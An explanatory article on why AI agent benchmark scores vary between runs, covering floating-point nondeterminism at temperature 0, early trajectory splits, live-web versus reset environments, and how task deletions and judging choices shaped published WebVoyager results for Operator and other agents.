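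Temperature 0 didn't make any of the six agents' scores less variable. Bjarnason and colleagues note that the spread sometimes grew, as when Qwen3-32B's standard deviation on nano-agent rose from 0.7 to 1.2. That rise could easily be chance, since with ten runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. Choosing temperature 0 for reproducibility may therefore make an agent perform worse without making its score more precise.

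### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even at temperature 0, when it always picks the most probable token, rounding in its calculations can change which token it picks from run to run.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens with the second 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Many language models run in BF16, a number format about this coarse, and perform an enormous number of such additions for every token.

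Rounding makes results vary only when the order of the additions changes. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, the order changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches. To keep the chip busy, the software divides up long sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so an evaluator who sends the same request twice can get slightly different probabilities.

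*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to thread scheduling, the unpredictable order in which parallel parts of a chip finish their work. Horace He of Thinking Machines disputes this. In his post, a test repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and gets exactly the same result each time. He also argues that the finishing order almost never affects a sum in the operations a model uses to produce text. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with either explanation, because they compared different batch sizes, chip types and numbers of chips rather than repeating one fixed setup.

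The strongest evidence for the batching explanation is that the variation disappeared once batch size could no longer affect the calculations. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

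A tiny change in a probability affects the text only when two tokens are nearly tied for first place. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word. Near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. Yuan and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 500 mathematics problems on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Over 90% of its answers diverged in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32, which stores many more digits but needs twice the memory and time.

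An evaluator who runs a model on private hardware can therefore remove most of this randomness, though the model will run somewhat slower. Only the provider can do this for a hosted model. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the two Qwen-based models on their own chips and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's service. With ordinary software, scores were not repeatable in either setup.

### From one token to a different outcome

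A changed token matters more to an agent than to a chatbot because the agent acts on what it writes. One of the benchmark's tasks involves Paginator, which splits long lists into pages in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent must add a method that lets programmers loop over those pages directly. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B on nano-agent at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". Neither had run a command yet, so the difference must have come from the model's own computation.

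The first attempt then searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory containing it. From then on the two were reading different text, which made their next steps more likely to differ. The first attempt had picked the right file, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second looked more widely at the code, found the right place and succeeded.

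Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference in wording that cascades into opposite outcomes. The example clearly illustrates how that could happen, but two attempts can't show that the wording decided the result. The mistake that caused the failure came later, and the first attempt might have avoided it by chance even with the same opening. Testing the claim would require restarting many attempts from each version of token 94 and comparing how often they succeed.

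Early splits are the rule, in any case. For each model on nano-agent, Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the first token at which they differed. These are the medians:

| Model on nano-agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | token 5 | token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | token 9 | token 32 |
| Devstral-2 | token 115 | token 212 |

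Temperature 0 delays the split by about 20 to 100 tokens. Trajectories run to thousands of tokens, so the typical split still falls within roughly the first 1%.

But different words don't always lead to different actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions answerable from a fixed set of documents. Even at a temperature of 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 2.3 different sequences of actions per question across its ten runs. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, averaged 4.2. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on half the questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that 60% of first divergences in agents' tool calls came within the first two steps, and that ambiguous instructions affected consistency more than the choice of model did.

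Different actions can still lead to the same result. On nano-agent, Devstral-2 either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 73% of the tasks, even though its trajectories had typically split near the start. Mehta found that 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where its runs behaved consistently, and attributes this to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a bad path. A majority vote over three runs therefore gained at most 2 points for any of the four models.

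Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to show more variance because small differences have more time to grow. Longer tasks may make trajectories vary more, but not necessarily scores. If a longer task lowers the agent's chance of passing from 50% to 5%, the score becomes more stable because nearly all runs fail, even though their trajectories may differ wildly. The experiment did not compare short tasks with long ones, so it did not test whether variance increases with task length.

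### Five attempts per task

Bjarnason and colleagues also estimated pass@5 and pass^5 from their ten runs. They give detailed results for two agents at their recommended temperatures:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks in at least one of five attempts, but fewer than one in six in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@5 as the performance that retries could achieve, but a user with an unfixed bug doesn't have the tests needed to identify the successful attempt.

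The paper's introduction and conclusion mention gaps of up to 24.9 points between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5, found for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The gap between pass^5 and pass@5 can be larger, and is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview in the table above. Devstral-2's pass@5 on R2E-Gym was about 60%, below the 63.8% it achieved in one attempt on nano-agent, so changing the scaffold improved its score more than four extra attempts did.

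### Does the variance formula predict the spread?

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, the standard deviation of a run's score would be √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation was lower, at 1.5 points, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others.

Five attempts produced both passes and failures on 52.9 − 15.5 = 37.4% of tasks, or 187 of the 500. Two runs disagree on 40% to 60% of such tasks, so counting disagreements, as with Browser Use's runs, predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points. The same calculation for Devstral-2 on nano-agent gives 1.0 to 1.3, and the observed value was 1.1. Both agents' scores varied about as much as they would if every attempt were independent, so there is no sign that anything made many tasks fail together in the same run.

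Stronger agents may be steadier on these 500 tasks. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* compares two runs of Qwen3.7 Max that scored 70.6% and 72.8%. The runs gave different results on 53 tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 points. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consults a project's past changes and averaged 80.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports 72.0% in each of three runs.

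These low figures need some caution. The 0.37 comes from five runs, so the true value could be as high as 1.1. The three runs with equal totals may have passed different tasks, and a fourth might not score 72.0%.

Smaller benchmarks are noisier. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) ran three agents five times on 50 tasks from a harder benchmark and found standard deviations of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.4 points. The paper treats its own agent's 2.0 as evidence of stability, but five runs are too few to distinguish even 2.0 from 3.4.

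Pass rates also leave out differences in quality between successful attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated a single task 52 times with each of six pairings of agent and model. The agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, with no network access except to the model. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million held-out flights. After excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the standard deviation within the median pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Grading contributed little to this variation, since retraining and rescoring a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

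### What carries over to web agents

Web agents use the same kinds of model on the same kinds of server, so rounding and near-ties affect them too, but Thinking Machines' software helps them less. With it, a coding agent at temperature 0 could in principle repeat an attempt exactly, as long as its commands also returned the same output each time. A web agent could not, because a new advertisement or a changed price alters the screenshot that the model receives, and reproducible arithmetic cannot remove differences caused by different inputs.

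The 1.5-point figure doesn't transfer directly to other benchmarks, since it depends on the number of tasks and on how close the agent's chance of passing each one is to 50%. The same instability per task would give 3.3 points on a benchmark of 106 tasks, close to the 2.9 estimated for Browser Use's agent. Live websites may add more randomness than this similarity suggests, because Browser Use's agent passed 84% of its tasks, which leaves less room for variance. It had about two-thirds of the maximum variance possible at its success rate, compared with half for DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym and a quarter for Devstral-2 on nano-agent. The websites and the judge may account for some of the difference, but so may the choice of tasks.

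Because the formula matches the coding results, evaluators of web agents can use it to check whether tasks are failing together. They can estimate the expected spread from the tasks where repeated attempts give different results, then compare it with the actual spread of whole-run scores. If the actual spread is clearly wider, something is making tasks fail together, and an outage or a block is the first cause to suspect. The test needs a fair number of runs, because five or ten give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation.

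Sandboxes also have environment errors, but the evaluator can do more about them. Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, had its tasks run with ample time, processing power and memory to find limits that would not affect the results. Version 4.0, which uses those limits, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. On the live web, an evaluator can allow more time for a page to load but can't add memory to the website's server.

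Both of Bjarnason and colleagues' scaffolds kept the full record of each attempt in the model's context. A scaffold that summarises or discards old pages might remove an early mistake, but it might also drop a detail the agent needs later. The experiment did not test which effect is larger.

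## Repeated runs on live sites and on sites reset before each run

Coding agents' results vary from run to run even when the agents don't use a live website, so some of the variation in web-agent scores must also come from the agent. It is harder to establish how much the live web adds. Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026) give one estimate in *PERSONATRAIL*. They ran a live-web evaluation three times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of the success rate never exceeded 1.4 points. They inferred that this variation mainly reflected changes in the live web.

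Each task in the benchmark comes with the browsing history of a simulated user. In some tasks, the request leaves out a preference, such as the user's favourite genre of book, and the agent has to infer it from the history. In others, the agent has to find a page the user visited on an earlier date. Of the 2,524 tasks, 1,530 involve one website and 994 involve two or three.

Yang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model used four methods: no access to the history, two existing memory systems, and their own system, PACMEM. To save money, they tested proprietary models such as Gemini on a 25% sample, or about 630 tasks. These are the success rates with PACMEM, with standard deviations over the three runs:

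| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a preference, one site | 59.5 ± 1.2 | 54.2 ± 1.1 |
| Find an earlier page, one site | 68.1 ± 1.0 | 65.4 ± 0.9 |
| Infer a preference, several sites | 23.1 ± 1.0 | 24.9 ± 1.3 |
| Find an earlier page, several sites | 52.2 ± 1.2 | 39.8 ± 1.4 |

PACMEM beat the best alternative by at least 8.2 points in every repeated comparison, so run-to-run variance does not explain its lead there. Yang and colleagues extend this conclusion to the four models they ran only once, which is riskier for the proprietary ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PACMEM led by 7.0 points on one-site preference tasks. If Claude's scores vary as much as Qwen's, using a quarter of the tasks would double the standard deviation of each score. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, nearly half of PACMEM's lead.

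### What temperature 0 leaves in

The model alone could have produced the whole spread, without any variation from the websites, even though all the models ran at temperature 0, which should make a model behave the same way each time. The six coding agents also ran at temperature 0, on 500 tasks with no live websites, and still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Qwen's standard deviations with PACMEM were similar, at 0.9 to 1.4 points on categories of roughly 500 to 765 tasks.

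That doesn't prove that it did, since web and coding tasks differ in many ways. The variation could also have other causes. PACMEM uses a language model to score the relevance of stored memories during each task, and another language model judges the outcome. Either could give a different answer on a second run even if every website stayed the same.

The comparison between the two models is also awkward for the web explanation. Gemini had a quarter as many tasks as Qwen, so with equally unstable tasks its standard deviations should have been about twice as large. They were about the same. Taken at face value, Gemini was much steadier than Qwen on the same collection of live sites, which suggests that much of Qwen's variation came from Qwen, or at least from how Qwen reacted to the sites. (If the repeated Gemini runs actually used the full benchmark, the two models were about equally steady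 and this argument disappears.)

Yang and colleagues also dropped sites that failed automated access tests. Before each evaluation round, their software replays recorded sequences of clicks, and a language model checks the tasks whose replays fail. They repair or exclude tasks that fail both checks. This screening is good practice for a benchmark, but it means the 1.4-point variation was measured on websites that are unusually easy to automate.

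Three runs can't show slow drift either. Runs a few days apart would be too close together to show it, and in runs months apart it would be hard to distinguish from run-to-run variance, except where the check before each round had already removed the affected tasks.

### Identical starts, different results

If the web were the main source of variation, agents should perform much more consistently on systems that the evaluator can reset. For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) installed 23 open-source business applications, including accounting, customer management and ticketing software, on their own machines. They wrote 106 long tasks that agents carry out through a browser, and restored the same software versions and data before each attempt.

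In one task, the agent has to handle an employee's grievance across several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted it three times. A task earns points for each checkpoint the agent completes, and this one is worth 28:

| Attempt | Points | Score | What the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.214 | Part of the work in the personnel system |
| 2 | 19 | 0.679 | Everything except the ticketing stage |
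| 3 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

On another task, which involves reimbursing an expense, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times.

Shi and colleagues argue that the environment can't explain these swings because every run started from an identical state. They attribute the swings to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to finish. This explanation is plausible, and it matches the behavior of the coding agents, whose trajectories usually split near the start. But even after a database reset, pages can load at different speeds, and a language model grades some of the checkpoints.

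The grievance task is also an extreme example. Across four models, the average of each task's best score in three attempts was about 8 points higher than the average score in one attempt. (Shi and colleagues call the best-of-three average pass@3, although it gives partial credit.) If each task's scores are roughly symmetric, the best of three exceeds their average by half the gap between the best and worst, so the average gap would be about 16 points, compared with 68 for Claude on the grievance task.

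A large swing on one task also has little effect on a benchmark's total. The standard deviation of Claude's three scores is 35 points. If scores on all 106 tasks varied that much, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the average score would be only 3.4 points. Under the strict measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, all three of Claude's attempts failed, so they would add nothing to the variance of its success rate.

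### An agent that almost never changed its result

In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found far more stable results with a stronger agent. They ran GPT-6 Astra five times at its low reasoning setting on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software such as spreadsheets and email. Each task started from a fresh virtual machine. The agent passed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and the other six in none. Its pass@1 was 87.2%, its pass@5 was 88.0% and its pass^5 was 84%.

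GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 40 of 106 live-web tasks from Browser Use, while Astra had mixed results on only 2 of 50, although their average success rates were similar, at 87% and 84%. The agents, the tasks and the grading differed as well as the environment, so the resettable environment may not explain the gap. Aggarwal and colleagues also excluded tasks that required live public websites, which left 295 of OSWorld's 369, and chose the 50 from those. When the infrastructure failed, they retried the attempt instead of counting a failure.

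The benchmark may also have been too easy to show much variation. Astra's average score with partial credit was 91.6% in four of its five runs, and four other configurations, from three different developers, also scored exactly 91.6%. That looks like a ceiling, where agents solve nearly all the solvable tasks and the few that remain are ones they could not complete or the grading did not accept. An agent close to such a ceiling has few tasks whose results could change between runs.

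The agent still varied in how it completed tasks. In one task, it had to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. All five attempts succeeded, but in one the agent entered formulas for successive rows and took 97 seconds, while in another it filled the whole column at once and took 40 seconds.

Despite this stability, the standard deviation of Astra's score was 1.8 points, higher than any figure in Yang and colleagues' live-web experiment. With 50 tasks, each failure lowers a run's score by 2 points. The two unstable tasks failed once each, and the scores show that both failed in the same run, which therefore scored 4 points lower than the other four. Independent failures would fall in the same run a fifth of the time, so this is no evidence that they were linked.

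### Benchmark size, difficulty and skill

The standard deviations from these experiments are hard to compare because the benchmarks have different numbers of tasks. If task outcomes are independent, multiplying each standard deviation by √(N/100), where N is the number of tasks, gives its approximate value on a benchmark of 100 similar tasks. The PersonaTrail rows below are for one-site preference tasks with PACMEM. Their task counts assume that the one-site tasks divide evenly between the two types and that the sample kept the same proportions.

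| Agent and tasks | Environment | Tasks | Success rate | Standard deviation | Rescaled to 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Browser Use | Live web | 106 | 84% | 2.9 (estimated) | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PersonaTrail | Live web | 765 | 54% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, PersonaTrail | Live web | 191 | 60% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | Stored code | 500 | 34% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
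| Devstral-2 on nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | Stored code | 500 | 64% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | Reset desktop | 50 | 87% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

After rescaling, the live-web results range from 1.7 to 3.0 points and the others from 1.3 to 3.4, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Each figure is imprecise, especially those from three runs, and the live web could easily add a modest amount of variation that this comparison doesn't detect. But nothing in the table suggests that live websites are usually the largest source of variation.

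Task difficulty and agent skill affect run-to-run variance because they determine how many tasks have uncertain outcomes. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the agents whose scores varied least were those without access to the browsing history. Without it, Gemini scored 0% on live websites in all three runs in three of the four categories, because an agent can't return to, for example, a page the user visited last Tuesday without knowing which page it was.

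Improving an agent can make its score more or less variable, since raising the success rate on a task from 0% to 50% adds variance and raising it from 50% to 100% removes it. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the run-to-run variance they measured for an old agent applies to a new one, even on the same benchmark.

### Changing the environment on purpose

Benchmarks differ in many ways, so a cleaner comparison keeps the agent and tasks the same and changes only the environment.

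Aggarwal and colleagues varied the screenshot timing. Their normal setup returns a screenshot two to three seconds after an action. A faster version takes less than 30 milliseconds, which is often too soon for the application to have responded. In one attempt, Astra opened the "Save As" window but needed a second screenshot to see it, because the first was taken before the window appeared. With the faster version, the average task took longer (99 seconds instead of 90), and the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five out of 50, though a difference of three tasks could be chance. Still, the example shows that timing can matter even when the starting state is identical, and evaluators have much less control over timing on the live web.

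Kara and colleagues introduced outright failures, using their WAREX proxy to interfere with the traffic between agents and websites. They tested agents built on GPT-4o on 660 tasks from WebArena and 112 from REAL, which both use imitation websites, and on the 643 live-web tasks in WebVoyager. They also tried adding an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. The success rates were:

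| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent took an average of 12.6 steps without an added fault but only about 3 with one, which suggests that it often gave up. WebVoyager's agent behaved differently because its scaffold sends it to Google when it meets an error. It could often continue from Google after a server error, but after a network error it almost always failed, taking 24 steps instead of the usual 17.

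One added instruction nearly eliminated the damage on WebVoyager, although the paper's text reports a gain of only 0.25% for server errors there, while its table shows 11 points. The instruction helped much less on WebArena, and on REAL the agent completed one fewer task under network errors when given it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer agents may refresh pages without being told.

The WebVoyager results suggest that "web noise" depends on the agent as well as the web. The same network fault lowered one version's score by 40 points and another's by 1. A brief outage adds a lot of variance to the score of an agent that gives up and almost none to that of an agent that tries again. If a developer compares the two on a day with many outages, part of the difference in their scores will reflect how they handle errors. That is a real difference in ability, but how much it affects the scores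 depends on the outages that day.

These experiments measure the effect of a fault, but not how often faults occur naturally. If network errors like these affected a random 2% of tasks, the original WebVoyager agent's score would fall by less than a point. Errors matter more when they occur together. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so if one of its 15 sites failed in this way for a whole run, the agent would lose about 17 successes, or 2.7 points. By comparison, if task outcomes varied independently, the score of an agent with a 42% success rate would have a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points on this benchmark.

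### Six versions of the same sites

*TimeWarp* tests how agents handle changes to a working site's interface when the goals and underlying data stay the same. It contains an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces based on different eras of web design. The oldest versions put search boxes at the bottom of the page and have no table of contents for long articles, while a modern version of the shop shows pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions, and the test set contains 103 of those goals. Programs check the answers, and the reported success rates are averages over three runs.

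The effect depended heavily on how the agent viewed the page. When Qwen-3 VL 8B received screenshots with numbered elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the oldest version to 21.4% on the fourth. When it received the page's code as text, its success rate ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. The spread was similar, at 8.1 points, when it received a text description of the page's elements. People succeeded about 97% of the time, whichever version they used.

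The 19-point range with screenshots is far too large to be chance, but chance could account for much of the 7- to 8-point range with text. With 103 goals and three runs per version, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of six versions if all the goals were equally difficult, and a smaller gap if they were not. The text agents may therefore have been even less sensitive to the interface than their range of scores indicates.

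Redesigns can also change which agent looks better. Training Qwen-3 4B on only the oldest version raised its success rate on that version from 22.0% to 23.0%, but lowered it from 18.8% to 9.7% on the fifth version, which represents today's web. A developer who tested only on the oldest version would have missed this drop.

This is evidence about drift rather than run-to-run variance, because repeated runs within a week would rarely span a change from a 1990s design to a modern one. It shows that scores from different years can differ a lot even if every task is still possible and every answer is still correct.

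### How to separate agent noise from web noise

None of these experiments measures how much of an agent's ordinary run-to-run variance comes from the live web. Yang and colleagues have software that could help, which replays fixed sequences of clicks on live websites without a language model. Repeating the same replays at different times would show how often the web changes enough to break a fixed route, because no model is involved that could cause the failures. This would probably overstate the effect on agents, since an agent can close a pop-up window that would stop a recorded script.

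To measure the effect on an agent, an evaluator could compare attempts made at the same time with attempts made at different times. Let w stand for the condition of the website during an attempt, and let p(w) be the agent's chance of success in that condition. If p̄ is the average of p(w) over time, the variance of a single attempt divides into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(w)(1 − p(w)) + variance of p(w)

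The average on the right is the randomness that remains when the website's condition is fixed. The variance of p(w) is the part that comes from changes in the website.

Suppose a site blocks the agent a quarter of the time, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it gets through. Its overall success rate is 60%, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The agent's own randomness contributes 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the blocking contributes the other 0.12. Two attempts at different times will disagree 48% of the time. Two simultaneous attempts will disagree only 24% of the time, because they are either both blocked or both admitted. The evaluator can use the gap between these rates to estimate the site's share of the variance, without knowing when the site was blocking the agent.

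Measuring the web's share of the variance takes many attempts if that share is small. Browser Use's runs disagreed on about 19% of tasks. If the web accounted for a quarter of that variance, simultaneous attempts would disagree on about 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on 106 tasks, an evaluator would need roughly nine pairs of simultaneous attempts per task, or about 1,900 attempts. The same attempts could also be paired across different times to measure the other disagreement rate. The grading would need to be reliable, because random errors by the judge would raise both rates and narrow the gap between them.

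A site may show different advertisements or page designs even to two simultaneous attempts, and this method would wrongly count the resulting variation as agent noise. Running two attempts at once might also trigger a block that neither would have triggered alone.

Recorded copies of the pages would solve both problems. The evaluator would run the same agent many times on both the live site and a copy made during the same period, with the same tasks, settings and judge. Variation on the copy would come from the agent, its software and the judge, and any additional variation on the live site would come from the web. But a recording contains only the pages and search results that somebody saved, so an agent that types an unexpected search would reach a dead end that doesn't exist on the real site. A working copy of the whole site, like those in *TimeWarp*, avoids this. A proxy like WAREX could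 then add delays and errors at the rates observed on the live site to test whether they account for the additional variation.

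## WebVoyager and Operator: why one agent scored 87% and 68.6%

Separating agent noise from web noise is useful when evaluators use the same tasks and judge. In 2025, three evaluations of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, used different tasks and judges, and their results ranged from 61% to 87%.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a post published when Operator launched that January, reports an 87% success rate on WebVoyager. Emergence AI, which also builds web agents, audited and rewrote the benchmark. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that Operator scored 68.6% on the new version. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 live tasks from Xue and colleagues, human graders passed 61.3% of Operator's attempts.

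| | OpenAI | Emergence AI | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 608 from WebVoyager | 535, revised from WebVoyager | 300 from Online-Mind2Web |
| Websites | 15 | 15 | 136 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Two people | Two or three people |
| CAPTCHAs | Not stated | A person may solve them | Protected sites left out |
| Success rate | 87% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

(CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors.)

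The details in the first column come from OpenAI's technical note *CUA eval extra information* (2025). OpenAI ran the model at a temperature of 0.6 with up to 200 steps per task, and removed 35 tasks as broken. In the note, OpenAI warns that WebVoyager results "may not be directly comparable" because teams tested at different times and removed different tasks. Its launch post gives the 87% score without that warning.

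### Why more runs would not close the gap

If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 1.4 points for OpenAI's score and 2.0 for Emergence's. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then at most 2.4 points, while the actual difference is 18.4. The 2.4 points include chance differences in which tasks were on each list, provided both lists came from the same pool.

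Linked failures could widen the spread, but probably not enough to explain an 18-point drop. Each site has about 35 of Emergence's 535 tasks, so losing one site for a whole run would lower the score by at most 6.5 points. Nearly three sites would have to fail completely to produce the drop, and Emergence's rules allow a retry after an outage.

Operator's results did vary on individual tasks. In OpenAI's repeated trials, it created a shopping list in Todoist ten times out of ten, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse on Redfin only three times out of ten. Averaging many runs would have removed this kind of luck from both scores, but a gap of between about 14 and 23 points would have remained because the two teams used different tasks and different judges.

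### What the audit found

Two people independently checked all 643 WebVoyager tasks for *Emergence WebVoyager*. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. An agent can't complete a task such as booking a room for a past date, so later evaluators had to delete these tasks or change the dates, and many did not explain how they chose the new ones.

The answers to other tasks depend on the time of day. One task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not open 24 hours, and the answer differs between noon and midnight, so Emergence replaced "now" with 10 a.m. Websites also vary with the visitor's location. ESPN's home page shows ice hockey in some countries and hides it in others, Amazon changes language, and visitors from the European Union often have to dismiss a cookie notice first. Emergence sensibly recommends running every evaluation from one country, but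 it did not test the same agent from two places to measure how much location affects the score.

WebVoyager starts each attempt on a particular site but lets the agent leave it. An agent that has trouble finding a vegetarian lasagna recipe on Allrecipes can look for one on Google instead. To test how well this shortcut works, Xue and colleagues built an agent that only typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Emergence's version of WebVoyager names the required site in each task and fails any attempt that finishes elsewhere.

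About 15% of the tasks barely needed a browser. One was to find the men's 100-metre world record, which a language model can probably recall from its training data. Emergence replaced such tasks with harder ones.

Some instructions were also ambiguous. A task to "book" a hotel near the Louvre only required the agent to find one, so Emergence changed the verb. Wording can affect an agent as well as its judge. In OpenAI's trials, Operator found a London concert hall eight times out of ten when the request gave a closing time and suggested checking the site's filters, but only three times without those hints. With ten attempts each, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the example is only suggestive.

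WebVoyager's creators tried to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show them intermittently. The developers of Wilbur and Agent-E, two of the agents in Emergence's comparison, counted a CAPTCHA as a failed task.

### A hotel in Bali, before and after

One of the expired tasks asks for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from January 1 to January 4, 2024. Emergence replaced these dates with a script that sets the arrival 20 days after the day of the evaluation and the departure 24 days after it. *Emergence WebVoyager* gives an example with dates of May 20 to May 24, 2025, which implies that the script ran on April 30.

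The formula stops the task from expiring and keeps its difficulty fairly steady. Many booking sites show a calendar that the agent must page through month by month. With an arrival date 20 days away, the agent never has to page past the next month. Agent-E's developers had instead added eight months to the original dates, which would move this stay to September 2024. An agent tested in February would have had to page through seven months, and one tested in August only one. By October the task would have expired again.

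The repair also changed the task slightly, from three nights to four. That probably makes little difference in Bali, where plenty of hotels have WiFi. Because the dates are relative, two teams using the same template can also face somewhat different tasks. If one team ran the script on December 12, the stay would begin on New Year's Day, when rooms may be much harder to find. It therefore helps if teams publish the dates the script produced.

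### Eight scores and their task lists

Emergence compared how different teams had run WebVoyager. The table below gives some of its entries. Emergence listed Operator's task count and judge as unknown, but OpenAI had published both in a January 2025 note, so the table includes them.

| Agent | Tasks | Judge | Location | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur | 643 | Automatic, one screenshot | Not stated | 53% |
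| Runner H | Not stated | Automatic, five screenshots | USA | 67% |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | India | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, then a full manual check | Not stated | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | Not stated | 83.5% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | Not stated | 85.8% |
| Operator | 608 | Automatic, GPT-4o | Not stated | 87% |
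| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, with failures rechecked by hand | Not stated | 89% |

The three highest scores are close enough for the deleted tasks to matter. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, OpenAI removed 35 and Skyvern removed 8. If all the deleted tasks counted as failures, Browser Use would score 81.4%, Operator 82.3% and Skyvern 84.7%, which reverses their order. Counting them as failures would be unfair if the tasks were impossible, but *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that many of Browser Use's 55 were merely difficult.

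Skyvern kept more tasks but made many of them easier. For one task, the agent originally had to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which often means going through several pages of results. Skyvern lowered the requirement to 4.5 stars.

Browser Use's grading also favoured a high score, because people rechecked only the attempts that the automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the judge wrongly fails 10% of the successes and wrongly passes 20% of the failures. The automatic score would be 69%, since the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Correcting only the wrongly failed attempts would raise it to 76%, which is further from the true 70% even though every correction is right.

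### Where the 18 points might have come from

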